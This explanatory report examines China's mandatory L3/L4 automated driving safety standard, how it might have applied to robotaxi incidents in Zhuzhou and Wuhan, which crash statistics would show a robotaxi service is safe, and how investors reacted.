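The standard, GB 44721-2026, is titled *Intelligent and connected vehicle — Safety requirements for automated driving system*. It covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not automated parking. The online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) gives the issue date as 30 July. The guide's compiler used several language models to write it and warns that it is not authoritative, though its main facts about the standard match MIIT's. The final text was public by 1 September, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

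The standard takes effect on July 1, 2027. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, China Daily, 2026) gives the date as "July 1" without a year, which has caused some confusion. *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (People's Daily Online, 2026) confirms the year.

China labels its mandatory national standards GB and its voluntary ones GB/T. The new standard is mandatory and replaces a voluntary one from 2024, GB/T 44721-2024. Companies may not make, sell or import products that don't meet a mandatory standard.

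Under both drafts, new models would have to comply from the day the standard takes effect, and already approved models from the start of the 13th month, according to SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) and its earlier summary of the February draft. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, calls this a 13-month grace period. But if July 2027 counts as the first month, the 13th begins on 1 July 2028, which would give manufacturers exactly a year. MIIT's August explanation does not mention existing models, so the July 2028 date is based on the drafts.

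The standard's effect on robotaxis already on the road is less clear. The timetable depends on product approval, which most of them lack because they run on temporary plates under city permits. According to Xinhua, two Level 3 models received conditional approval in 2025. A robotaxi maker will have to meet the standard when it applies for approval, and Shanghai requires approval or its equivalent for full commercial service. Before that stage, a city could make compliance a condition of its permits, but MIIT's explanation does not require it to.

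### What the manufacturer must show

The duties fall mainly on the vehicle's manufacturer. According to MIIT's explanation, given in English in Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer must have a safety policy, manage risks, check that its safety measures work, and keep improving them. It must do this during design, production and the years after the car goes on the road.

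The February draft explains more clearly what risk assessment involves. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), an American law firm's analysis based on an AI translation, describes a "safety case", which MIIT calls a safety file. In it, the manufacturer explains what the automated driving system does and how its parts fit together. The manufacturer then identifies hazards, grades them by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (the car industry's scale for how dangerous a malfunction would be) and presents evidence that it has controlled them. The appendix on the safety case was the longest part of the 62-page draft.

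The file has to connect claims to evidence. Ian (2026) notes in *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* that a company can't just cite its test mileage or the number of cities it covers. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will leave an expressway lane safely after losing its data link. It might argue that the sensors, maps and computer needed for the manoeuvre are all in the car. Its evidence could include simulated link failures and track tests with the connection switched off. Ten million kilometres of driving with a working link would add almost nothing to this argument.

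#### Tests and scenarios

During development, the manufacturer must run simulations, closed-course tests and road tests. Before approval, the authorities assess the company's safety management and review the safety file, and an outside body carries out confirmation tests. The confirmation tests also combine three methods, each with its own voluntary standard: GB/T 41798 for closed-course tests, GB/T 44719 for public-road tests and GB/T 47025 for simulation.

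Simulation, track tests and public-road tests each make up for a weakness in another. A simulation can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times, but it may get the grip of a wet road or the behaviour of a sensor wrong. A track test uses the real car but covers few situations. Public roads have real traffic, but testers can't safely arrange for a pedestrian to step out just in front of the car.

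Sidley reports that the February draft required tests involving system failures, complex traffic and encounters with vulnerable road users (people such as pedestrians and cyclists). Sun Hang, a drafter of the standard and chief engineer of the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute, told Xinhua that the test scenarios include electric bicycles. He gave this as an example of how the standard suits Chinese roads better than the United Nations regulation on automated driving.

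#### The pass mark

An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and attentive" human driver, and must not create unreasonable risks for its users or anyone else on the road. Sidley criticises the February draft for leaving words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "sufficient" undefined. The draft's few numerical criteria applied largely to Level 3.

The missing numbers could decide whether a car passes. At 40 km/h, a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds travels about 8 metres before braking, and one who takes 1.5 seconds travels about 17. Both might count as competent and attentive, so the same car could pass if the tester uses the slower driver as the benchmark and fail if the tester uses the faster one.

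American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but Chinese authorities must approve each model before it goes on sale. Sidley therefore expects vague criteria to leave officials considerable discretion. They could be strict after an incident like the Wuhan outage or lenient when the government wants the industry to grow.

The standard also doesn't list required sensors. The published text does not mention lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as Xpeng's vice-president Yu Tao pointed out in June after claims spread online that Level 4 cars would need it. Ian explains that a car can rely on cameras alone if it passes all the tests. The supplier complained that Hello had fitted too few sensors under its robotaxis, but the standard would not prohibit this in itself. Regulators would have to find out through the tests and the safety file whether the car missed anything important.

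### Level 3 drivers and information for users

The most specific rules that MIIT and its drafters have publicised are for Level 3. According to Sun Hang, the car must check that the driver is in the driver's seat and wearing a seat belt. It must also assess the driver's condition from at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, in cycles of no more than 30 seconds. That is a long time on a motorway, where a car at 120 km/h covers a kilometre in 30 seconds.

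If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must make a minimal-risk response. The February draft required the car to be able to change lanes and stop where it would not block traffic.

The manufacturer must tell users the system's level of automation, where and when it works, its limits, how it controls the car and what the user has to do. It can do this through the manual, its website and the screen in the car. The system must show clearly whether it is ready, active or switched off, and it must be safe to activate and deactivate.

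These rules suit private owners best. A robotaxi passenger won't read the manual, so the screen matters more. In Wuhan, staff did not arrive by the time given in a message on one passenger's screen. The publicised rules cover information about the automated driving system but set no time limit for reaching a passenger or answering an emergency call.

### What a Level 4 car must do without its data link

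A Level 4 car can't rely on a driver to take over when something goes wrong. Sun Hang said its minimal-risk response aims to move the car to a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic and stop there. A Level 3 car has to reach the side of the road without obstructing traffic, which he described as a lower requirement.

The drafts also limited remote assistance. The Level 4 appendix in the February draft allowed staff to help remotely in situations the system could not handle, such as collisions, malfunctions or passenger requests. Sidley adds that the draft set requirements for monitoring the connection with remote staff and managing the exchange of information. Ian says the June draft bars a Level 4 system from relying on remote assistance for the driving task, which is the continuous work of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road.

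The commentary on the outage by 数智研究社 describes the most specific rule. It reports that the June draft requires an automated driving system to carry out a reasonable control strategy with its own onboard resources, rather than leave the problem to remote staff, when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. This is the only known account of that wording, but it is consistent with Ian's description, and TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance.

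The rule does not ban control centres. A remote worker could still suggest a route around roadworks or speak to a passenger, but the car would need a safe plan in case that worker became unavailable. This would be a difficult change for a service like the one Smith described in Wuhan in 2025, where a remote driver could take over the steering and brakes. Chongqing's new regulation on automated vehicles, in force since 1 November 2026, expressly allows a safety officer to take over a car through a cloud platform. The two rules are compatible as long as the car can reach safety when nobody takes over.

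"Reasonable" leaves some room for interpretation. A manufacturer could argue that stopping immediately is reasonable because the car cannot call for help if something else goes wrong. That argument would be weak on an expressway, since the aim of a Level 4 response is to get the car out of traffic. It would be stronger if the fault had also affected the sensors or steering.

### Would the standard have helped in Zhuzhou?

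#### The pedestrians at the crosswalk

Several requirements would apply to a car approaching pedestrians as car 3009 did. The February draft required that the system's driving not result in a collision and that it obey traffic law, including crosswalk rules. The final standard also compares the system with a competent driver, who would allow for a wet road.

If the unnamed insider is right that the car could not stop in time on a slick surface, its speed was probably the main failure. If a car brakes at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one, its braking distance from 40 km/h is about 9 metres in the dry and 15 in the wet. To stop within 9 metres on the wet road, it would have to be travelling at no more than about 30 km/h.

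According to Sidley, the February draft tied a Level 3 car's permitted speed on motorways and urban expressways to its detection range and how hard it could brake. The Level 4 rules on detection and driving were shorter and more general. A similar speed rule for Level 4 cars in cities would have been directly relevant to the Zhuzhou crash. Published descriptions of the tests don't mention a wet crosswalk, so a car could conceivably pass without facing the conditions the insider described.

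Another mandatory standard may fill part of this gap. In September 2026 the authorities opened a consultation on how to test whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules. The draft road safety law would require every automated model to pass such a test before receiving product approval.

#### The person under the car

The February draft required the system to reduce the severity of a collision and stop afterwards. Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024) shows that, before the Zhuzhou crash, the voluntary standard already had a clause on stopping when the system detects a collision. If the passenger's account of 28 November is right, her robotaxi did not follow that clause when it drove on for 200 metres.

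A duty to stop helps only if the car detects the collision and stays stopped while somebody is underneath. This could conflict with the Chinese standard's aim that a Level 4 car should normally move out of traffic. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian because it tried to pull over after hitting her. A car that follows the standard therefore needs a reliable way to detect when moving would make an injury worse. None of the published accounts describes a specific requirement to detect a person under the car. The safety file would be the natural place to address this hazard, and inspectors could reject a file that omitted it.

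#### Hello's decisions and the missing data

The standard would have been less useful against poor management by an operator, such as Hello's decision to keep its Zhuzhou service running after the collision reported on 28 November. The manufacturer must monitor safety once a car is in use, but MIIT's explanation includes no rule for when an operator should suspend a service.

Investigators should have better records of future crashes. The February draft required a data recorder, often called a black box, as *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported. A separate mandatory standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024, came into force on 1 January 2026, less than four weeks after the Zhuzhou crash. In September the Supreme People's Court said that courts may order manufacturers and operators to hand over complete records when the records are needed to establish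 the cause of a crash. None of these rules requires companies to publish the data, so outsiders could still not know what caused the next crash.

### Would the standard have helped in Wuhan?

If the Wuhan cars stopped because they lost their link to Baidu's servers, the standard addresses that outage much more directly than the Zhuzhou crash. Cars that met the standard would have used their own sensors to leave the fast lane and, where an elevated road had no shoulder, to drive on to the next exit.

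The standard might have made no difference if Carscoops was right that Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop. In that case, the link was working and the cars followed the command. Separate mandatory standards cover outside cyberattacks and faulty software updates, but not an operator's own emergency command. The safety file could require a manufacturer to consider such a command as a hazard, but in practice that will depend on how broadly inspectors define the system they are reviewing.

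The standard's largest gap is common-cause failure, in which one fault stops many cars at once. Inspectors approve a model of car and check how individual cars respond to faults, but the main difficulty in Wuhan was that so many cars stopped together. A car that stops in a quiet side street meets the aim of the minimal-risk response, but 100 of them could fill the side streets around a hospital. None of the requirements MIIT has publicised limits how many cars may depend on one server or specifies how many rescue crews and telephone operators a fleet needs.

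Cities have begun to regulate some of this themselves. Shanghai's new rules for testing and demonstration took effect on 30 October 2026. When a driverless car gets stuck, the company must send staff to it within 15 minutes. The company must normally have one remote safety officer for each car, though officials can approve as few as one for every three. Even at that ratio, a fleet of 100 cars would need at least 34 officers on duty, who could answer many more calls at once than staff in Wuhan seem to have managed. After certain serious crashes or events, the company must suspend operations immediately and report what happened.

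The 15-minute rule would still be hard to meet in a mass outage. A company with five crews could reach only the first few cars in time. The rule gives companies a reason to keep more crews ready or to build cars that rarely need them, but it applies only in Shanghai.

Xinhua reported that MIIT also plans a companion standard for exchanging and managing data on safety events. If the standard requires operators to report the time and cause of every unplanned stop, authorities could see when many cars fail together and look for a common fault. MIIT has not said whether the standard will cover stops in which nobody is hurt.

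### Did either event change the text?

Work on the rules began years before both events. According to SESEC, the committee responsible for car standards consulted on a draft of the voluntary standard in September 2022. That standard took effect in 2024. Officials appear to have registered the project for its mandatory replacement in 2025, based on the project number, 20256778-Q-339. SESEC reports that MIIT opened the consultation on the replacement on 12 February 2026, 68 days after the Zhuzhou crash.

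The Zhuzhou crash could have influenced this draft, but probably not much. Officials are unlikely to have written 62 pages of technical rules in the ten weeks after the crash, especially as they based much of the text on United Nations rules that were already well advanced. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems*, a news article, mentions earlier accidents as background, some of them fatal and some involving robotaxis, but it doesn't trace any clause to Zhuzhou.

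The timing is clearer for the Wuhan outage, which came after the draft and so can't have been the reason for its Level 4 appendix or its limits on remote assistance. On 26 March, five days before the outage, the Institute for Global Automotive Regulatory Research (2026) published a list of the draft's contents that already included a separate appendix for Level 4. Sidley's description of the limits on remote assistance comes from the same consultation draft.

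The consultation closed on 13 April, and MIIT published the draft for approval on 16 June. The versions compare as follows.

| | February draft | June draft | Final standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Models already approved | From the 13th month | From the 13th month | Not mentioned in MIIT's explanation |
| Required safety level | Competent, attentive driver | Competent, attentive driver | Competent, attentive driver |
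| Level 4 remote assistance | Limited role, with monitoring of the connection | No reliance on it for the driving task; the car must cope if it fails | Covered |

The explicit rule on failed communications is the only sign that MIIT may have changed the standard because of the Wuhan outage. It appears in an account of the June draft but not in Sidley's summary of the February draft, and 数智研究社 discusses it in the context of the outage. But that article does not say the rule was new, and Sidley could have left it out of a short summary. A requirement to monitor the connection would also make little sense unless the car had to respond when the connection failed.

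Official lists of changes don't resolve this. Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) lists the revisions in the June draft under almost the same headings as the institute's March list. The March list compares the draft with the 2024 voluntary standard, and the June list appears to do the same, so neither shows what changed between March and June. Comparing the two Level 4 appendices would show those changes.

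Even if a sentence was added between the drafts, the Wuhan outage did not necessarily prompt it. During the same period, negotiators were finishing the United Nations regulation on automated driving, which governments adopted in Geneva in the week of 22 June. China helped lead that work, and MIIT wanted its own standard to cover the regulation's core requirements. Ian attributes the standard's emphasis on proving safety partly to robotaxi incidents in China and abroad, but does not name any.

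The outage may still have made companies less willing to oppose the Level 4 rules, since it gave regulators an obvious example of why a car should cope without its data link. It did not bring the rules into force any sooner, as MIIT kept the start date of 1 July 2027 that it had proposed in February.

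## What would show that a robotaxi service is safe?

Approval tests show how a car handles situations its testers chose. Once the car is in service, the best evidence of safety is how often it hurts, endangers or strands people over a known distance. China's operators regularly publish how far their cars have driven, but they rarely publish how often these incidents happen.

### What rides, cities and kilometres measure

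Every ride and kilometre is a chance for something to go wrong, which safety researchers call exposure. Calculating a crash rate requires measuring exposure, because ten crashes in a million kilometres are much worse than ten in a hundred million. But exposure alone doesn't show that a service is safe, because it keeps growing after an accident as long as the other cars keep driving.

At least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic during the Wuhan outage, but the service's totals for distance and cities don't reflect this. Baidu reported 240 million autonomous kilometres and 22 cities in November 2025, before the outage. By the end of October 2026, after it, the totals had risen to more than 390 million kilometres and 30 cities, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. In its second-quarter results, Baidu (2026) still described its safety record as "outstanding", the word it had used before the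 outage.

### Measures that would have registered Zhuzhou or Wuhan

#### Injuries per million kilometres

This measure is the number of crashes in which someone is hurt, whoever is at fault, divided by the distance driven. It is most useful when operators separate serious injuries from minor ones and report how many people were hurt.

The Zhuzhou crash would clearly have counted as serious, since it put two people in intensive care. Hello has not published how far its cars had driven by then. But even if 30 cars had each covered 200 kilometres a day from the start of August, the total, including the earlier 70,000 kilometres, would be less than 900,000. That is more than one serious crash per million kilometres, compared with about 0.13 for human drivers in the American cities where Waymo operates, based on Waymo's public safety data. A fleet as safe as those drivers would still have had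 roughly a one-in-ten chance of a serious crash over 900,000 kilometres, so Hello could have had bad luck.

Wuhan would not have registered at all, since police reported no injuries.

#### Serious near misses

A serious near miss is an event in which only hard braking, a swerve or luck prevented a serious crash. Engineers often define it by the time to collision, which is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. A car travelling at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian 11 metres away has a time to collision of one second. An operator could count every event in which this time fell below a fixed threshold, using data that its cars' sensors already collect.

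Near misses happen more often than injuries, so counting them can reveal a danger earlier. The Apollo Go car that drove into a construction pit in Chongqing without hurting its passenger was a near miss. Hello might have spotted the danger in Zhuzhou this way before 6 December, although nobody knows whether its cars had close calls with pedestrians. In Wuhan, the count would have risen only if it included drivers who swerved around stationary robotaxis.

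#### Stoppages in live lanes

An operator should count each time a car stops in a traffic lane for more than, say, a minute when neither traffic nor a signal is holding it up. The Wuhan outage would have added at least 100 such stops in one evening.

But 100 stoppages come to only about three per million kilometres over the roughly 34 million kilometres that Apollo Go's cars drove in the third quarter of 2026. So the operator should also publish the largest number of cars that stopped at the same time.

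#### Time to rescue a passenger

Rescue time should run from when the car stops or someone first calls for help until the passenger is out of danger. Operators need to publish both the typical time and the longest. In Wuhan, the longest reported waits were nearly two hours.

The same measure should cover people outside the car. *Robotaxis* (Li, 2024), a China Daily article, pointed out that an injured passenger or road user has to wait for the operator to send someone. Nobody has published how long it took to free the person trapped in Zhuzhou.

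| Measure | Zhuzhou crash | Wuhan outage |
|---|---|---|
| Rides, cities, kilometres | No | No |
| Injuries per million kilometres | Yes | No |
| Serious near misses | Perhaps, as an earlier warning | Yes, if other drivers' swerves count |
| Stoppages in live lanes | Barely: one car, after a crash | Yes |
| Time to rescue | Yes, if it covers people outside the car | Yes |

### How much does a clean record prove?

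An operator that has recorded no deaths or injuries cannot conclude that its true rate of either is zero. The "rule of three" gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with that record.

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at a constant average rate of r per kilometre, and each death is independent of the others. The chance of no deaths in n kilometres is then e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If a fleet has driven n kilometres without causing a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is therefore about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of no deaths over that distance would have been less than 5%.

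In August 2026 Baidu reported more than 240 million fully driverless kilometres but did not give a number of deaths. (The 240 million in its November 2025 results covered all autonomous driving.) If there were no deaths, the upper limit on the death rate is 3/240,000,000, or one per 80 million kilometres. For an operator with one million kilometres and no deaths, the limit is one per 333,000 kilometres. Hello's 70,000 kilometres before its trial service supported a limit of one per 23,000.

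These limits mean little without a human benchmark, and the most detailed benchmarks come from the United States. The table gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without an event to show, with 95% confidence, that it does better than American drivers. The first two rows use Waymo's benchmarks. The third uses crash counts from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers.

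| Type of crash | Human drivers in the US cities | Clean distance needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any injury | one per 430,000 km | 1.3 million km |
| Serious injury or death | one per 7.7 million km | 23 million km |
| Death | one per 73 million km | 220 million km |

A million kilometres without an injury would not even be enough to show that a fleet injures people less often than these drivers do. Baidu's 240 million kilometres would be just enough to show a lower death rate, provided there had been no deaths. A single death would raise the upper limit on that rate to about one per 51 million kilometres, and Baidu could no longer claim on this basis that its cars did better.

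The American benchmarks are only a rough guide to Wuhan or Zhuzhou. Even within the United States, human drivers on surface streets in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). A fair test of Apollo Go would need crash rates for human drivers in the same Chinese cities, on the same kinds of road.

The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant and that events are independent. New software can change the risk overnight, and some of the 240 million kilometres may have been driven with software that has since been replaced. Events are not independent if many cars can fail from the same cause. A fleet could drive for years without a death and then have several in one evening because of a fault in a shared server.

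### Why a new operator cannot borrow another's record

The n in the formula must include only kilometres driven by the service whose risk is being estimated. Hello's cars were very likely Baidu models, but Hello ran them on different roads and from its own control centre, so Baidu's kilometres can't be included in Hello's total.

Experience in the United States supports this caution. Teoh and colleagues judged which crashes reported by robotaxi companies were serious enough that a reasonable person would call the police. The share was 35% for Cruise and 18% for Waymo, although both had permission to run driverless cars in San Francisco. The gap doesn't prove that Cruise drove worse, because the two companies drove at different times and on different roads. But no one could have predicted Cruise's higher share from Waymo's record.

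Even one company's record may not carry over to its next city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin the two rates were about the same, though that result is based on just two crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has yet to operate.

### What Chinese operators have published

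Baidu made its best-known safety claim in May 2024. According to Li, its vice-president Wang Yunpeng said that Apollo Go's cars had had one-fourteenth as many insurance claims as human drivers over the previous two years.

Claims can be good evidence, because insurers record them for robotaxis and ordinary cars alike. But Wang's statement, as reported, lacks nearly everything needed to check it:

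- the number of claims and the distance driven
- whether the comparison is per car or per kilometre
- which human drivers Baidu chose, and in which cities
- how many of the cars had safety drivers
- whether the count includes damage that Baidu paid for directly

The second gap alone could change the result a great deal. If a taxi drove 400 kilometres a day and a robotaxi drove 200, a robotaxi fleet with one-fourteenth as many claims per car would have one-seventh as many per kilometre. Claims data also leave out some failures. A passenger who was stuck on an expressway for an hour and accepted a half-price coupon probably did not make an insurance claim.

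Pony.ai's vice-president Zhang Ning went further in 2024 and said autonomous driving was ten times as safe as human driving. By that May, the company had tested driverless cars over 3.5 million kilometres. On the American benchmarks, it would have needed about 230 million kilometres without a serious injury to show a tenfold advantage in serious crashes. The road record could not have supported the claim, though Zhang may have had simulations or other tests in mind.

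Baidu gave a more useful figure in early 2026. Citing internal data, it said that airbags deployed on average once every 12 million kilometres, according to the car news site EVMagz. Counting airbag deployments requires less judgement than deciding what counts as a "major accident". Over the 300 million kilometres that Baidu had reported by then, the average implies about 25 deployments.

It is unclear whether Baidu counted crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed or only those in which its own car's did. Waymo reports one crash per 5.6 million kilometres on the first definition and one per 32 million on the second. Baidu's crash rate would be about half of Waymo's on the first definition and nearly three times Waymo's on the second. On both, it is lower than the benchmark for human drivers in the US. But hitting a pedestrian often doesn't set off a car's airbags, so Baidu's figure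 could omit a crash like the one in Zhuzhou.

Apollo Go also advertises more than 330 million kilometres "without a single major accident". Its total had passed 300 million by February 2026 and 350 million by August, so the company probably made this claim after the Wuhan outage. If so, it did not count the outage as a major accident.

Outside testers have published little. The Wire China quotes the German consultancy P3, which rated Pony.ai and WeRide close to Waymo in most categories of driving performance and design. P3 saw "more variability" at Baidu, including more interventions by safety drivers. Such tests can reveal clumsy driving, but no consultancy can cover the millions of kilometres needed to measure the rate of serious injuries.

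### How Waymo measured its injury rate

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study is an example of fuller evidence. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compares 127 million miles (204 million kilometres) of driverless Waymo travel with human driving in the same places and at the same times. *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted the paper, which covers more than twice the distance of an earlier study in the same journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

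The researchers took data on Waymo's crashes up to September 2025 from the federal government's public files. For human drivers, they used 2023 police crash records and traffic figures from the counties that contain Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They used detailed traffic counts to work out how much people drive by time of day and day of the week.

Timing matters because the share of driving done overnight is four times as high for Waymo's cars as for the average person. Between midnight and 4 am at weekends, human crash rates were 2.7 to 6.2 times the overall average. People who drove where and when Waymo does would crash 1.4 to 1.7 times as often as drivers in general.

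Against this adjusted benchmark, the results were:

| Crash outcome | Waymo's difference from human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any injury | −82% | −77% to −88% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | −86% | −80% to −93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | −90% | −78% to −100% |

Waymo says the first row amounts to 359 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. That implies roughly 80 such crashes, compared with about 440 for human drivers. The company says fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison, even over this distance.

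Waymo's own researchers did the study, but the crash files are public, and anyone can download the report numbers behind Waymo's results. Teoh and colleagues, who do not work for Waymo, used a different method and also found a large advantage. They read the reports of 736 crashes, removed those too minor for a reasonable person to report, and compared the rest with police records. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

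A subtler problem is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless cars in American crash reports had no passengers. In a sample of more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving robotaxis and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only robotaxis with passengers raised the first figure to 44%, which removed about two-fifths of the gap. Empty cars do reduce injuries, but they don't make the ride safer for someone who gets in.

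Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. On its public data page, which now covers 271 million miles, Waymo assumes that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes and raises the human crash rate to account for them. With this adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% lower than that of human drivers. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The study does not count stranded passengers. Waymo's stoppage in San Francisco in December 2025 came after the study period, but a similar event during that period would have changed the results only if someone had been hurt or an airbag had deployed. An operator could match Waymo's injury rate and still have an outage like Wuhan's.

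### Who must report crashes, and who can read the reports

Since 2021, companies in the United States have had to report crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) if the system was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. At first, the rule covered any physical contact. Since 16 June 2025, the threshold for property damage has been closer to the one for ordinary police reports. NHTSA publishes the reports as downloadable files, and Jang found 2,450 separate crashes in them from 2021 to August 2026.

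If the Zhuzhou crash had happened in Phoenix, Hello would have had to file such a report. The form has fields for the car's speed before the crash, the state of the road surface, whether a driver was on board or remote, and how severe the injuries were. These are among the main facts still missing in Zhuzhou a year later. An American reader could probably have looked them up within months, without waiting for the police to decide who was at fault.

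The American files have serious gaps too. Companies write the descriptions themselves and can black out parts of them. Jang found that in at least 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, the company didn't mention the airbag in its description. Several companies may also report the same crash, so Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents before they could begin their analysis.

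The largest gap is mileage, because companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not how far their cars drive. Only Waymo volunteers enough detail for researchers to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The system would also miss most of an outage like Wuhan's, since it might cover the collisions but not the cars that stopped in a fast lane without crashing.

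Chinese robotaxi companies report mainly to officials, and Shanghai's new rules require them to do so after certain serious crashes. Regulators may therefore know a great deal about the Zhuzhou crash and the Wuhan outage. But no Chinese ministry or city is known to publish a list of robotaxi crashes like NHTSA's, and MIIT has not yet released its planned standard for data on safety events. Outsiders can find out how far Chinese robotaxis have driven but not how many crashes they have had, whereas in the United States the crashes are published and the distances are missing.

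Baidu worked under a stricter disclosure rule in California, where companies testing automated cars had to report their mileage and how often a human took over. For 2019 it reported six takeovers in 108,300 miles with four cars, the lowest rate of any company listed, according to TechNode's *Baidu tops California's new self driving report* (2020). A year earlier its rate had been almost 90 times as high. Baidu attributed the drop to expanded testing, but a company can also lower its rate by choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before they step in.

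Steven Shladover, a Berkeley engineer who has worked with California's regulators, was unimpressed by the data he saw from Chinese companies there. He told The Wire China that one company had made its car drive aggressively, with little margin for safety, to impress investors on a demonstration ride. A count of takeovers would not have shown a problem with that ride unless someone had taken control of the car.

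## Did investors start to put safety first?

Investors probably did not start to put safety first. Robotaxi shares fell in April 2026 on news of the permit freeze, which threatened the companies' growth. In their latest results, the listed operators still put revenue, fleets and coverage first. Pony.ai included safety among its highlights, but as a reason for cheaper insurance. Hello raised about $100 million nine months after the Zhuzhou crash, mainly for computing power and AI development.

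### The share falls of 29 April

On 29 April 2026, when Bloomberg reported the freeze, Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 3.9%. Pony.ai and WeRide each fell by around 2%, according to The Star's version of the report. Hu, who argued in May that investors had begun to price in safety risk, gave a smaller fall for Baidu and larger falls for its rivals. The investor site Stocktwits quoted overnight US trading for Pony.ai and WeRide.

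| Source | Baidu | Pony.ai | WeRide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bloomberg, in The Star | up to 3.9% | about 2% | about 2% |
| Hu | 2.8% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Stocktwits | nearly 4% | 5.7% | 2.8% |

The figures probably differ because they come from different exchanges and times of day. Bloomberg gives Baidu's largest loss during trading, so the shares could have closed with the smaller loss that Hu gives. Stocktwits is the least reliable of the three because it dates the Wuhan outage to 30 March.

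Comparing each share with a market index just after the Zhuzhou crash, the outage, the freeze and the return of permits in July would help show whether investors were worried about safety, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Falls this small are hard to interpret without one. Suppose a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the index and fell 2% on 29 April. If the index lost 1% that day, the share would probably have lost 1.5% anyway, leaving only 0.5 percentage points to attribute to the freeze. If the index gained 1%, the share would probably have gained 1.5%, leaving 3.5 points.

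The effect of the Zhuzhou crash on share prices would be hard to detect even with an index. Hello's robotaxi company is not listed, and Baidu, which probably made the car, has only a small part of its business in robotaxis.

When Bloomberg reported the freeze, Pony.ai's shares had already fallen around 30% in 2026 and WeRide's almost 10%. The Wuhan outage happened during that period, but it involved neither company's cars and would not explain why Pony.ai's shares fell about three times as much as WeRide's. Bloomberg pointed out that neither company had made a profit and that both needed to invest heavily in new products and expansion abroad.

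### Lost growth or fear of accidents?

By 29 April, investors had known about the outage for four weeks. They learned that day that companies could not expand. Bloomberg cited a Soochow Securities estimate that the Chinese industry would be worth 83.1 billion yuan by 2030. The industry can't reach that size with several thousand cars, so a halt to expansion lowers the value of the shares even if the existing cars are safe.

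Investors could have sold shares in Pony.ai and WeRide at lower prices just because they expected profits to arrive later, without changing their minds about how often robotaxis crash or strand people. If all of a company's value comes from future profits, which investors discount at 10% a year, delaying every profit by t years lowers that value by 1 − 1/1.1^t. A delay of two and a half months lowers it by 2%, and a delay of seven months by 5.4%. These are close to the lowest and highest falls reported for the two companies.

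WeRide's later results also fit this explanation. More than 90% of its robotaxi revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from outside China. If the share was similar in April, the freeze threatened little of WeRide's robotaxi revenue at the time, and investors who sold because of the freeze were mostly worried about the company's future business in China.

Hu could reply that investors who care only about growth now have a reason to care about safety, since one company's failure can stop permits for every company. This is the best argument that they priced in the risk. But such investors would worry about the next permit freeze, not about passengers, so the return of permits in July would have reassured them even though the cause of the outage was still secret. Investors who put safety first would have kept asking for the cause.

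### The shares after permits returned

The end of the freeze did not bring a lasting recovery. WeRide's US shares fell by 7.09%, 11.04% and 8.58% on 18, 19 and 20 November, a combined loss of about 24%, according to *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng). Each of these daily falls was larger than any that the three sources reported for a company on 29 April, although no new robotaxi outage or permit freeze is known from the November week.

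Pony.ai's US shares closed at $3.70 on 18 November, the day it published its results, down from $14.50 at the end of 2025. 凤凰网 calculated in a separate article that Pony.ai's shares had lost about three quarters of their value in both New York and Hong Kong. The US shares had fallen 30% by late April, which implies a price of roughly $10, so most of the loss came after the report of the freeze. The largest figure for the fall on that news, 5.7%, accounts for about $0.60 of the $10.80 lost over the year.

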